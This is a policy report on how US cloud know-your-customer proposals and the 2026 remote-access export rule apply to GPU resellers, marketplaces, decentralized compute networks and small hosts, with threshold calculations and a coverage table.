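# GPU marketplaces, small resellers and decentralized compute networks as gaps in cloud know-your-customer rules

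## How GPU time is sold and what customer identification means

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are and to keep a record of their identities. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. The US government began extending them to cloud computing in January 2021, when the president ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of American cloud companies. A second order, in October 2023, called for reports on foreigners who rent computers to train large AI models. Both orders led the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, to propose a rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

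Know-your-customer rules are easiest to apply to large cloud companies. But customers can also rent the same chips from small firms that resell someone else's capacity, from websites where independent owners list their machines, and from networks that pay chip owners in crypto tokens. Whether these sellers leave a serious gap in the rules depends first on how GPU time is sold and what a customer check involves.

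### Chips, servers and clusters

A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first made GPUs to draw images, but AI models need the same sort of arithmetic, and most now train and run on GPUs. Nvidia's H100 is the usual unit of comparison.

The standard H100 server holds eight GPUs. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) puts its price at about $270,000, or $256,400 without some parts that customers rarely use. A cluster is a group of such servers on a fast internal network. The paper's example cluster has 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers, and most of the clusters that specialist GPU clouds were then building had 2,048 GPUs or fewer.

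The network is a large part of what the customer pays for. GPUs must keep exchanging results during training, so a typical H100 server has eight links of 400 gigabits per second for that traffic alone. Ordinary traffic to storage and the internet needs only 25 to 50 gigabits per second per GPU. Renting a thousand GPUs in one hall is therefore not equivalent to renting a thousand spread over a hundred owners, even at the same hourly price.

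Few users of these machines want to own them. Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers rent out computing power, storage or networking over the internet and keep the hardware. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, the customer can install and run software of its own choosing, including the operating system, but does not manage most of the underlying equipment. Some customers rent a virtual machine, which is a share of a server, while others rent the whole server, known as bare metal. Lawyers who write about export controls call all of this "remote access". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the term means using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without ever receiving the chips.

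### Who sells

The largest sellers are the hyperscalers, which are general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They can borrow more cheaply than anyone else in the market and, according to Patel and Nishball, charge the highest prices.

The next group is the neoclouds, which mainly rent out GPUs. In 2024 Patel and Nishball counted four giants among them (CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius and Lambda), the largest of which had or planned well over 100,000 H100s or their equivalent. They also tracked a couple of dozen newcomers, most of which had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had not yet installed any.

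A reseller buys or leases computing time from another provider and sells it to its own customers. Many resellers are small, and nobody seems to have a good count of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 American firms. It got the low figure by assuming that there are no domestic resellers, and the high one by adding every telecommunications reseller in the country, because any of them might also resell cloud capacity.

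A GPU marketplace is a platform where many independent owners offer GPU time and renters choose among the offers. The owner or operator of each machine is called its host. The platform generally owns no GPUs and makes its money by taking a cut of each transaction. Patel and Nishball note that the customer may not be able to see this cut. Vast.ai is an example. Analysys Mason's *Neocloud GPU-as-a-service (GPUaaS) providers* includes the company among its case studies but classes it as a marketplace, not a neocloud. A decentralized compute network is a marketplace that runs its matching, payment or rewards on a blockchain, usually with its own token.

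The small end of the market has many firms and little volume. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, tracked 209 GPU providers, up from 124 thirteen months earlier. They reviewed 84 of them and estimated that these covered 95% of the market by volume, which leaves about 5% for the other 125. The count covers companies, so it gives little indication of how many individual hosts are on the platforms.

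Large cloud companies also rent computing capacity from smaller ones, and almost anyone in this market can become a reseller. Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month on capacity from neoclouds in 2024. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), from SemiAnalysis, the research firm Patel and Nishball write for, describes hyperscalers that sign four- or five-year contracts with a neocloud and resell the computing time to an AI developer. The neocloud can then borrow against its contract with a very creditworthy customer, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue. SemiAnalysis had also heard of smaller renters dividing up their clusters and subletting the pieces.

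"GPU resale" can also mean selling used hardware. The buyer of a used card gets a physical object, so the rules on selling and exporting goods apply to the sale. When rented time is resold, the chip stays where it is and only the right to use it is transferred. Cloud KYC concerns rented time, so it is relevant to used cards only when their buyers rent them out, as new hosts or small providers.

### From owner to renter

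Take one H100, in a server that belongs to a mid-sized neocloud. The example is invented, though each link in it is ordinary.

The neocloud rents space and power from a colocation company, which houses other firms' servers in its data centers. According to Uptime Institute (2025), even CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, historically relied on colocation companies to expand quickly. The colocation company knows its tenant and can see how much electricity it uses, but has no dealings with the people who use the chips.

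The neocloud leases the server to a reseller for a year. It knows the reseller's name, has a contract with it and receives its payments. If the lease is for bare metal, the reseller controls the operating system and everything that runs on it, and the neocloud sees little of that.

The reseller rents the server to its own customers for some of the year and lists it on a marketplace, as a host, for the rest. The marketplace has one account for the host and another for whoever rents the machine. Because the marketplace takes the order and passes on the payment, the host does not need to learn the renter's name.

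So the neocloud that owns the machine knows the reseller, the reseller knows the marketplace, and the marketplace knows the renter, or at least the renter's account. Only the marketplace can connect the renter with the machine, and it may not know that the neocloud owns it. The renter could also be training a model for somebody else.

A renter can often trace a machine back up this chain to its owner. Nanos and colleagues looked up who had registered the internet addresses of the machines they tested, and in numerous tests of smaller providers the registrant was Oracle, CoreWeave or AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The owner has no comparable way to look up a customer's customer and depends on each intermediary to pass the name along.

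A small reseller of a big provider's machines and a host who lists their own hardware on a marketplace can look alike to a renter. The reseller's supplier is a large company that a government can reach, and that company can write identity checks into the reseller's contract. The host has no such supplier, so the platform is the natural place for a check. If the platform does none, the job falls to the host.

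### The steps of a check

Suppose a foreign company asks a cloud provider for 64 GPUs. Under the 2024 proposal, the provider would first have to collect at least the customer's name and address, the means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that many providers already collected all of this. Commenters had told the department that practice varied and that providers normally required an email address and a payment method.

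Customers may give false details, so the provider has to verify what it collects, using documents or other means. The Bureau would let each provider choose its methods, provided they support a "reasonable belief" about who the customer is. The provider would also have to decide in advance what to do when verification fails, including when to refuse or close the account. It would set all of this out in a written customer identification program.

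Because a customer can be a shell company, the provider must also identify the owner behind it. The 2024 proposal adopts the concept of a beneficial owner, an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. Export controls depend instead on where the customer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered. A provider can correctly identify either the owner or the headquarters without knowing the other.

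Screening means comparing the names with official lists. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest using the US sanctions list and the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions. They take most of their scheme from banking, and providers would keep monitoring customers after an account opens, as banks do. A provider would watch for a project that outgrows its stated scope, or for use that looks like training when the customer described something else. It could do this without reading the customer's code or data, because it already knows how many chips the customer has, how they are networked and how many hours they run.

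The provider then keeps the records, which under the 2024 proposal would mean for two years after the account closes or is last used. The government learns about a customer without asking only when the provider files a report. The Bureau would have providers report a foreign customer's large training run, while Egan and Heim would have them report a customer who fits a high-risk profile defined by the government.

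These steps all cover only the provider's direct customer. If the neocloud in the example carried out all of them on its reseller, it would learn a lot about the reseller but nothing about the renter. Egan and Heim would therefore have providers investigate sublessors where relevant, and the 2024 proposal would require resellers to run their own checks.

### What governments want the checks for

The oldest purpose of customer identification is tracing cyberattacks. Attackers rent servers, use them and move on to others before investigators can obtain the attackers' details through legal process. The Bureau of Industry and Security complains in particular about foreign resellers of American cloud services, who might not track identity at all. The amount of computing power rented hardly matters for this purpose, because an attack can be carried out from a single server without a GPU.

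Export controls became relevant because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, among others, but a company can rent the same chips in a third country without importing them. The US remote access rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, addresses large arrangements of this kind. Its threshold is about 750 H100s, or some 94 eight-GPU servers, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers of chips to foreign data centers must now obtain records of the data centers' own KYC checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

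The third purpose is to notice very large training runs, so that a government learns early who is building the most capable models. Egan and Heim would measure a run by its total number of calculations, which a provider can work out from its bills. For example, a customer who rents 1,024 GPUs for 90 days uses about 2.2 million chip-hours, and multiplying that by the chip's speed gives an upper limit on the calculations done. They would set the threshold around the scale of GPT-4, which they estimate cost $50 million to train, and leave smaller customers alone.

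How much an unchecked small seller matters depends on which of these purposes customer identification is meant to serve. A host with two servers leaves a real gap for anyone tracing an attack, but it is negligible for discovering large training runs unless a customer can combine a great many such hosts into one job. People arguing about "the KYC gap" often miss this distinction.

### What a glut would mean

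A glut is a period in which more GPU capacity is for rent than customers will take at prices that cover its full cost, including the purchase of the server. At Patel and Nishball's lower price, a server costs about $32,000 per GPU. That is about 91 cents per GPU-hour if the server is rented without a break for four years, before the owner pays for the network, electricity, space or interest. Once the owner has bought the server, that money is spent, so renting it out at any price above the running costs is better than leaving it idle. Capacity therefore stays on the market during a glut, and its owners have a reason to look for customers they would once have ignored.

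List prices may be slow to show this, and idle machines would be an earlier sign. SemiAnalysis points out that providers of on-demand GPUs, which customers rent without a long contract, usually keep prices fixed for long periods and let the share of machines in use rise and fall.

In spring 2026 GPU time was scarce. The price of a one-year H100 contract had fallen to $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025, after neoclouds with spare machines had competed hard on price. By March 2026 it had risen to $2.35, and on-demand capacity had sold out across all GPU types. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* gives a price of about $2.65 for May. Many investors still expected an eventual oversupply. A customer identification rule that works during a shortage, when sellers can pick their customers, may work less well when they cannot.

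The two questions are whether a glut would move GPU capacity to sellers that the rules miss or barely reach, and whether price competition would weaken compliance among the sellers that the rules cover.

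## Which sellers the US rules and proposals reach

The United States has no general know-your-customer rule for cloud companies in force. A rule proposed in January 2024 would make American providers of any size identify their foreign customers. Since 19 November 2026, the remote access rule has restricted what foreign data centers may do with advanced chips. It applies based on the hardware and mostly matters once customers have the equivalent of several hundred H100s. Whether a small seller falls under either depends on where its machines are, who owns them and, on a marketplace, who counts as the seller.

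### The 2024 proposal

The proposal's reach depends on a few definitions, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* reproduces from the official text. The definition of IaaS covers virtual machines, bare-metal servers and free trials, so it clearly includes GPU time rented by the hour. It probably doesn't cover services that only return answers from the seller's own AI model, because customers cannot install anything on them.

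A provider is any "United States person" that offers such a product. The term covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law (with their foreign branches) and anyone located in the United States. The definition sets no minimum number of machines, so read literally, it makes an IaaS provider of someone in Ohio who rents out the graphics card in a desktop computer. That person needs a written customer identification program. The program has to suit the provider's size and risks, so this one could be short, but the seller would still have to collect all the required details from each foreign customer.

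When the Commerce Department first consulted on the rule in 2021, commenters disagreed about how broadly to define a provider. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, many wanted the definition to be as wide as possible, while others wanted to exclude companies that sell software or development platforms but no raw computing. Commenters also argued that the rule should exclude foreign subsidiaries of American providers. The proposed text names foreign branches but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad, so the Bureau seems to have agreed. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, still warned of harm to "a wide range of companies in the Internet ecosystem".

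The identity checks are for foreign customers, but to find out who is foreign, a provider would have to determine whether every potential customer, and every beneficial owner of a customer, is a US person. Once it has verified that they all are, the other duties no longer apply. An American seller with almost no foreign business would still need a procedure for determining which customers are foreign.

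American resellers count as providers in their own right. A firm that only resells could, by agreement, adopt its supplier's identification program instead of writing its own, but it would still have to run the checks.

The proposal would cover foreign resellers indirectly, by requiring American providers to ensure that each foreign reseller of their products keeps a written program with the same minimum checks. The Commerce Department has little power over a small company in another country, but it can penalise the American supplier, which can stop supplying the reseller.

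The proposed rule covers a single foreign reseller more clearly than a chain of two. In its commentary, the Bureau uses "foreign reseller" to mean a foreign person with an account at a US provider. If that reseller sells to a second foreign reseller, the second has no such account. The first would have to identify the second as its customer, but it is not clear that anyone would have to make the second identify the people who use the machines. The definition in the proposed text may reach further, because it refers to an IaaS account without specifying whose.

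A provider would have to report a large AI training run when it has "knowledge" of a transaction that could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model whose capabilities might help with cyberattacks. "Knowledge" has its export-control meaning, which includes awareness of a high probability. The report would identify the person and the training run. A foreign reseller would report to its American supplier, which would forward the report to the department. The Bureau left the technical conditions for a "large" model to later interpretive rules, so the proposed definition sets no computing-power threshold. A host with eight GPUs would hardly ever have anything to report, because nobody can train such a model on eight GPUs and the host sees only its own machine.

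A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks for itself, for a type of account or customer, or for one of its foreign resellers. It would have to submit a written description of its security practices for deterring abuse, and the Secretary of Commerce would decide whether they were good enough. The exemption seems more useful to a company with a security department than to a two-person reseller.

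The Secretary could also order "special measures" that prohibit or put conditions on accounts, either for customers from a whole country or for particular foreign persons. One ground for ordering them is that a significant number of people in a country offer American IaaS products that others then use for cyberattacks. These measures are the proposal's most direct answer to careless foreign resellers, and they would not need the resellers' cooperation because the American provider would close the account.

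#### The two orders and the proposal's status

The identity checks, exemptions and special measures come from the January 2021 order, which President Trump signed under emergency-powers laws. The AI-training reports and the explicit duty to make foreign resellers verify their customers come from the October 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

The revocation removed the stated basis for the two parts of the proposal that matter most for rented GPUs. The 2021 order does not depend on the 2023 one, and the Commerce Department can still base a basic KYC rule on it. The 2021 order also calls for procedures to identify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of cloud products, so it could support some checks on a reseller's customers. But a final rule that kept the training reports would probably need a new order or another legal basis.

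The Bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule, so for now the proposal shows what a general KYC rule might look like, but nobody has to comply with it. The last step recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* is the end of the comment period on 29 April 2024. If a final rule were issued, providers and their foreign resellers would have a year to set up their programs, according to a summary on Mondaq.

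### The remote access rule

The remote access rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export-control rules. It covers advanced AI chips, the servers that contain them and some related software and technology. Anyone who exports or re-exports these items, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the items are destined for a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to or for restricted-country companies. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

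#### What the threshold amounts to

TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. A second article in National Law Review (2026) explains that it is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times the bit length of the operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the covered chips in a group, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

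The 758th H100 takes a group over the threshold, raising its total from 11,984,824 to 12,000,656. A customer who rents whole servers of eight would pass it with the 95th server. Press reports round the number of H100s to "about 750".

Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. According to National Law Review, it takes 334 of Nvidia's B200s, 223 of its B300s or 574 of AMD's MI325X chips. Nvidia sells a rack of 72 B200s, and five of those racks exceed the threshold. Because the rule sets the threshold in TPP, the number of chips needed to reach it will keep falling as chips improve, unless the Bureau raises the figure.

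The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Bureau never enforced and has now repealed, would have allowed each customer 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. The new threshold is 45% of that. This is still a lot of computing for a small firm, since renting 758 H100s at the May 2026 price of $2.65 per GPU-hour costs about $2,000 an hour, or $17.6 million a year.

The threshold measures how fast a cluster can compute, not how much computing a customer does. A company that rents 757 H100s for a year uses 6.6 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold. That is three times the 2.2 million chip-hours used by 1,024 GPUs running for 90 days, yet the shorter job exceeds the threshold from its first hour if the rule sets no minimum period. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to the size of a training run, which is what Egan and Heim wanted to measure.

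#### How the rule makes sellers ask questions

A note in the rule addresses sellers who might avoid a knowledge-based license requirement by not asking questions. For example, a supplier selling 2,048 H100s to a data center in Norway is expected to obtain information about the data center's own KYC checks, and to be able to give it to the Bureau, to show that it lacks knowledge of a forbidden use. Those checks have to cover whether any customer is owned or controlled, directly or indirectly, from a restricted country.

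If the data center refuses to provide this information or does not have it, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before the sale or apply for a license. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that "control" goes beyond ownership, so a shareholder register may not be enough.

If the answers are satisfactory and the sale goes ahead, the supplier must tell the data center that it will need the Bureau's authorization if it later puts the chips to a restricted use. Suppose that after two years the data center rents 800 of the chips, totaling 12.7 million TPP, to the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company. The data center then needs a license because the Bureau treats this change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips have not moved or changed owners.

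Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) notes that the duty applies to anyone in possession of a covered item, including individuals, even if they had no part in the original export. A neocloud that bought its servers second-hand therefore has the same duty as one that bought them from the manufacturer.

#### Resellers and other intermediaries

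The rule also counts indirect access. If the data center in the example rented the 800 chips to a British reseller, which then rented them to the Chinese company, the total for restricted-country companies would be the same. The data center would need a license if it knew or had reason to know about that access. Katten warns that an "opaque reseller or broker arrangement" can trigger the requirement.

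The remote access rule can also apply when a customer keeps the chips for its own use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule extends to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a company from a restricted country, helps to train them or merely provides models to it. On this point the rule goes further than the 2024 proposal, whose definition of a customer covers only the party to the contract.

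Katten advises data centers to write contracts that prohibit restricted-country use and resale and let them audit and suspend customers. It also advises them to track the combined usage of each group of related customers. Foreign data centers that follow this advice will ask resellers to name their customers and, in a few cases, the people or companies behind those customers. A reseller does not hold a supplier's license, but its supplier could still cut it off.

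A small foreign operator with 500 H100s in total has only 7.9 million TPP, so no combination of customers at that one site can pass the threshold. Its chip supplier will presumably still want a KYC record. A neocloud with a cluster of 2,048 H100s could rent 757 of them, or 37% of its capacity, to Chinese customers before it needed a license under section 744.24.

#### Adding up customers and sites

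The Bureau counts capacity at one data center or across "linked data centers". These are separate sites joined by networks that let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", in the definition Steptoe quotes. The link can be digital, without a dedicated cable between buildings. A neocloud that runs 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Stockholm as one pool would count 800.

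Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule does not clearly settle whether a data center operator must combine its customers when applying the threshold. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, they exceed the threshold together but not separately. This matters a great deal for small sellers, because a data center with many small Chinese customers would have to apply for a license only if those customers were combined.

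Lawyers also describe the restricted customers somewhat differently. Most say the license requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a broader group that includes entities located in a restricted country or controlled by individuals there. Under the narrower description, a person in Shanghai who rents GPUs in their own name might not count as a company.

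#### Exceptions and deadlines

Data centers that already provide a "significant volume" of computing to restricted-country companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that a data center must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. They also note that the rule does not define "significant volume", although the 12,000,000 threshold is the obvious candidate. The Bureau will decide applications case by case. It is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

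The ordinary license exceptions do not apply. The rule has one exception, for computing that serves only "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The supplier must report such arrangements. Katten noticed that the Bureau's commentary seems to contradict the exception, since operators of these systems would have 90 days before they needed a license.

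### Two controls with no 758-chip threshold

An older provision may pose a greater risk to small foreign sellers. Since October 2023, Section 744.23 has required a license to export advanced chips "for" a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Many companies took this to mean only exports to such a company. In the commentary to the new rule, as Holland & Knight quote it, the Bureau maintains that Section 744.23 always covered exports to a data center in a third country if a restricted-country company was the data center's exclusive or primary remote user. Primary means more than 50% of total computing capacity.

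This test depends on the customer's share, not the number of chips. In a data center with 400 H100s, a Chinese company becomes the primary user at 201, far below 758. The older test is stricter for any site with fewer than about 1,516 H100s, because half of that site's capacity is less than 758. A single large customer can easily dominate the very small providers that section 744.24 does not cover.

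The test could apply to single machines. Steptoe describes it as covering the exclusive or primary user of the "item", and asks whether a provider can still rent bare-metal servers to Chinese customers. If the item is the server, a customer who rents a whole server is its exclusive user. Holland & Knight quotes wording that refers to the data center's capacity, which is a more lenient measure. It is also unclear how the rules treat an operator that buys chips for general use and finds its main customer later. Section 744.24 expressly treats a change of use as a transfer, but the Bureau's reading of section 744.23 concerns whom the chips were exported for.

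The other control applies when someone buys the hardware. The new rule requires a license to send advanced chips and servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. In the first five countries, buyers with a US headquarters or ultimate parent do not need the license, but their supplier must file monthly reports. The control therefore applies to a would-be host in Singapore buying one H100 server, before it has rented out any computing time, and to a Malaysian company selling a used one within Malaysia. License reviews can keep chips away from a doubtful seller of computing time, but they do not identify that seller's later customers.

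### Chips inside the United States

A Chinese company can rent ten thousand H100s in Texas without triggering section 744.24. The section governs exports, re-exports and transfers, and the export regulations define a transfer as a change "within a foreign country". A chip that goes from a factory or port to a data center in Texas and stays there is neither exported nor transferred in this sense. The National Law Review adds that the Bureau's note on KYC records refers to the "foreign data center" and its commentary to data centers outside the United States. WilmerHale found no exception for US companies that run data centers abroad, so the same provider might need a license to serve a customer from a data center in Norway but not to serve that customer from one in the United States.

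The 2024 proposal would cover most of these cases. It applies to IaaS products owned by a US person or operated on US territory, so an American provider would have to identify the Chinese company in Texas before opening an account for it. Without a final rule, providers have no comparable duty. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) pointed out that American cloud companies do have to obey trade sanctions and other export controls. They therefore have good reason to screen customers against official lists, but screening a name is of limited use if nobody has verified it.

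Inside the United States, neither hyperscalers nor hobbyists who sell compute have to run a general program of identity checks. At least on paper, this gap is larger than any at the small end of the market. It also weakens any claim that customers will go to small sellers because the large ones have to check identities. Large companies may do more checks than the law requires, but that difference comes from company policy.

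### The dispute over legal authority

The Bureau's power to control remote access is in doubt. Export-control law covers goods, software and technology, and a person who rents a chip in another country receives none of these. The Bureau also took this view for years. WilmerHale quotes the Bureau's earlier guidance that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations). The Bureau reasoned that the service provider does not ship or transmit anything controlled to the user.

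The Bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act. The bill would expand the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale see the bill as awkward for the Bureau because it suggests that the Bureau does not already have this power.

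The Bureau answers that it controls the chip and what people do with it after export. This argument is most convincing when a supplier sells new chips, because the chips cross a border and the government can attach conditions to the sale. The rule also counts it as a transfer when a data center that lawfully bought its chips years ago takes on a new customer, and there the argument is least convincing because nothing has changed hands. A court could plausibly uphold the Bureau's power over new sales but reject its power over new customers. Chip suppliers would then still have to ask for KYC records, but operators could change their customers freely once the chips were installed. That would benefit resellers and marketplace hosts, many of whom work with machines that are already in place.

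Another problem with the reinterpretation of section 744.23 is that it applies to past conduct. National Law Review describes companies that built data centers in Southeast Asia to serve China, believing this was lawful. The Bureau now says that some of these arrangements have been violations since 2023 and encourages the companies to report themselves, though Katten advises them to talk to a lawyer first.

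### Hard cases at the small end

#### Who the provider is on a marketplace

An American platform that owns no GPUs and lists the machines of a few thousand hosts around the world appears to be the provider under the 2024 proposal. The proposal defines a customer as whoever contracts with the provider to open an account, and an account as a formal business relationship with a record of transactions. The renter signs up with the platform and pays it, and the platform keeps the records. As the provider, the platform would need one identification program and would check each renter once, whichever host the renter chose.

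Even then, the program might not cover every machine. The duties apply to American IaaS products, meaning those that a US person owns or that someone operates in the United States. The text supports reading "product" as either the machine or the platform's service. If it is the machine, a German host's server in Frankfurt is not an American product, and the platform could rent it out without checking the customer. If it is the service, an American company owns it, so the duties apply wherever the server is.

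The platform might also argue that it only introduces buyers to sellers and that the hosts "offer" the computing. Each American host would then count as a provider and need its own written program, although the marketplace may never tell it who the renter is. Foreign hosts would have no duties unless they were reselling American capacity. The Commerce Department would have to supervise thousands of people with a server or two each, instead of one company.

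When a foreign platform has American hosts, those hosts are US providers, and the platform could count as a host's foreign reseller if it has an account with that host. An amateur host in Ohio would then be responsible for making sure that the platform checks identities, a duty that seems very unlikely to be enforced.

The same problem is more extreme for decentralized compute networks, because there may be no company between host and renter that could be the provider. Accepting cryptocurrency would not by itself exempt a seller from the proposal, which lists wallet addresses among the payment details to collect. But it is doubtful whether a rental that software arranges and settles on a blockchain is a "formal business relationship". If it is not, there is no account and the duties do not apply.

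#### Whether scattered hosts are a data center

The remote access rule applies to anyone who has the chips, so it avoids the question of who the provider is. But it raises the question of what counts as a data center. Most people would not call a server in a spare bedroom a data center, and it is not obvious that a few thousand such servers become one when they are listed on the same website.

The hosts' machines could perhaps count as "linked" data centers. The definition depends on what the machines do together, not on who owns them. A marketplace that matches each renter with one machine does not share resources or balance workloads between its hosts, and it has no reason to replicate data across them. A network that divides one customer's job among many hosts comes much closer to meeting the definition, because it pools their resources, shifts work between them, and may keep copies of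 the data in several places. Its lawyers could still argue that each host is too small to be a data center, so the network cannot consist of linked data centers.

Even if the machines did count as linked, the government would also have to show knowledge. Each host might have only eight of the 800 chips and see one anonymous renter. The network's software might hold a record of the whole job, but software is not a person who can apply for a license, and the network's operators may not possess any chips. In practice, the rule seems unlikely to reach such hosts unless a company coordinates them and knows who the customer is.

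#### Consumer cards and landlords

The rule covers chips and equipment in certain export-control categories, chiefly 3A090 and 4A090, and only covered items count toward aggregate TPP. Gaming cards outside these categories therefore add nothing to the total, however many a renter combines. Each covered card adds its own TPP, so a renter would need 2,274 covered cards, each with a third of an H100's performance, to pass the threshold.

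The place of consumer cards in the chip controls has long been uncertain. One license exception, known as NAC, depends partly on whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter". Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing* noted that the Bureau had corrected its rules without explaining the phrase. The phrase leaves room for argument because a card that Nvidia markets to gamers might end up in a rack with a hundred others. The NAC exception would not help under section 744.24, which allows no license exceptions. How the controls treat a host who rents out consumer cards depends on the card's category.

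Colocation companies are the last group whose coverage is unclear. The 2024 proposal would probably leave them out because they do not offer computing, but export controls pose more of a risk to them. Even before the new remote access rule, Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warned that operators who only house their tenants' GPUs could be liable for restricted chips or sanctioned users in their buildings, including users who come in through a sub-tenant. The remote access rule applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, and a colocation company that controls access to the building might meet either condition.

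### Duties in other countries

Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The government would then know how many chips a data center has but not who rents them. The United States also imposes some KYC duties abroad by contract. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows certain chips to go to China only if the recipient uses "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The Commerce Department has also threatened import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion of the remote access rule, which gives their governments a reason to adopt checks before the United States asks for them.

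### Coverage by type of seller

In the table, "covered" in the last column means that section 744.24 can require a license once restricted-country companies have access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The column leaves out the half-of-capacity test in section 744.23 and the licenses for buying hardware in particular countries. Where the text is ambiguous, the entries give the more natural reading or mark the point as unclear.

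| Seller | 2024 proposal (not in force) | Remote access rule (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| US cloud company, machines in the US | Covered | Not covered |
| US cloud company, machines abroad | Covered; unclear for subsidiaries incorporated abroad | Covered |
| Foreign cloud company, machines in the US | Unclear: depends on whether the company counts as "located" there | Not covered |
| Foreign cloud company, its own machines abroad | Not covered | Covered |
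| US reseller of capacity in the US | Covered | Not covered |
| Foreign reseller of a US provider's capacity | Covered through its supplier | Machines abroad: covered through the operator. Machines in the US: not covered |
| Foreign reseller that buys from another foreign reseller | Unclear | Same as the row above, but harder for the operator to see |
| US marketplace platform that owns no GPUs | Unclear: probably covered for machines in the US | Machines abroad: unclear. Machines in the US: not covered |
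| Small host in the US | Unclear: covered if the host is the provider | Not covered |
| Small foreign host with its own machines abroad | Not covered | Not covered alone; unclear if linked with others |
| Decentralized compute network with no company in the middle | Unclear | Machines abroad: unclear. Machines in the US: not covered |
| Colocation company | Probably not covered | Machines abroad: unclear. Machines in the US: not covered |

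## Three views of the gap

Many small sellers fall outside the US rules or are hard to classify under them, and people who work on cloud controls disagree about how much that matters. Sponsors of remote-access bills argue that restricted customers will use whatever route the law leaves open. Researchers such as Egan and Heim would thoroughly check only the very largest users of computing power, whom small sellers could hardly serve. Critics of the rules reply that identity checks mostly burden lawful customers, and that some customers will switch to sellers who don't check. Nearly all of these people have large data centers in mind, such as those in Malaysia or Virginia, so their arguments do not always apply to a host with one server.

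### A refused customer tries the next seller

Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, sponsored the Remote Access Security Act in the House of Representatives. "Our export controls are only as strong as the weakest link," he argues in his office's *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026). In his view, the controls stop companies aligned with the Chinese Communist Party from buying a chip but not from using the same chip over the internet. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22.

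Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act. They argue that if the government can prohibit the export of a technology, it should also be able to control remote access to it (Senator McCormick's office, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Their concerns include spyware, hacking tools, and the training of AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction.

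In June 2026 two other members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), from Congressman Gottheimer's office, describes the problem as China renting restricted chips from American cloud companies when it cannot buy them. The remote access rule still leaves this route open wherever the machines are in the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says cloud access is now "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

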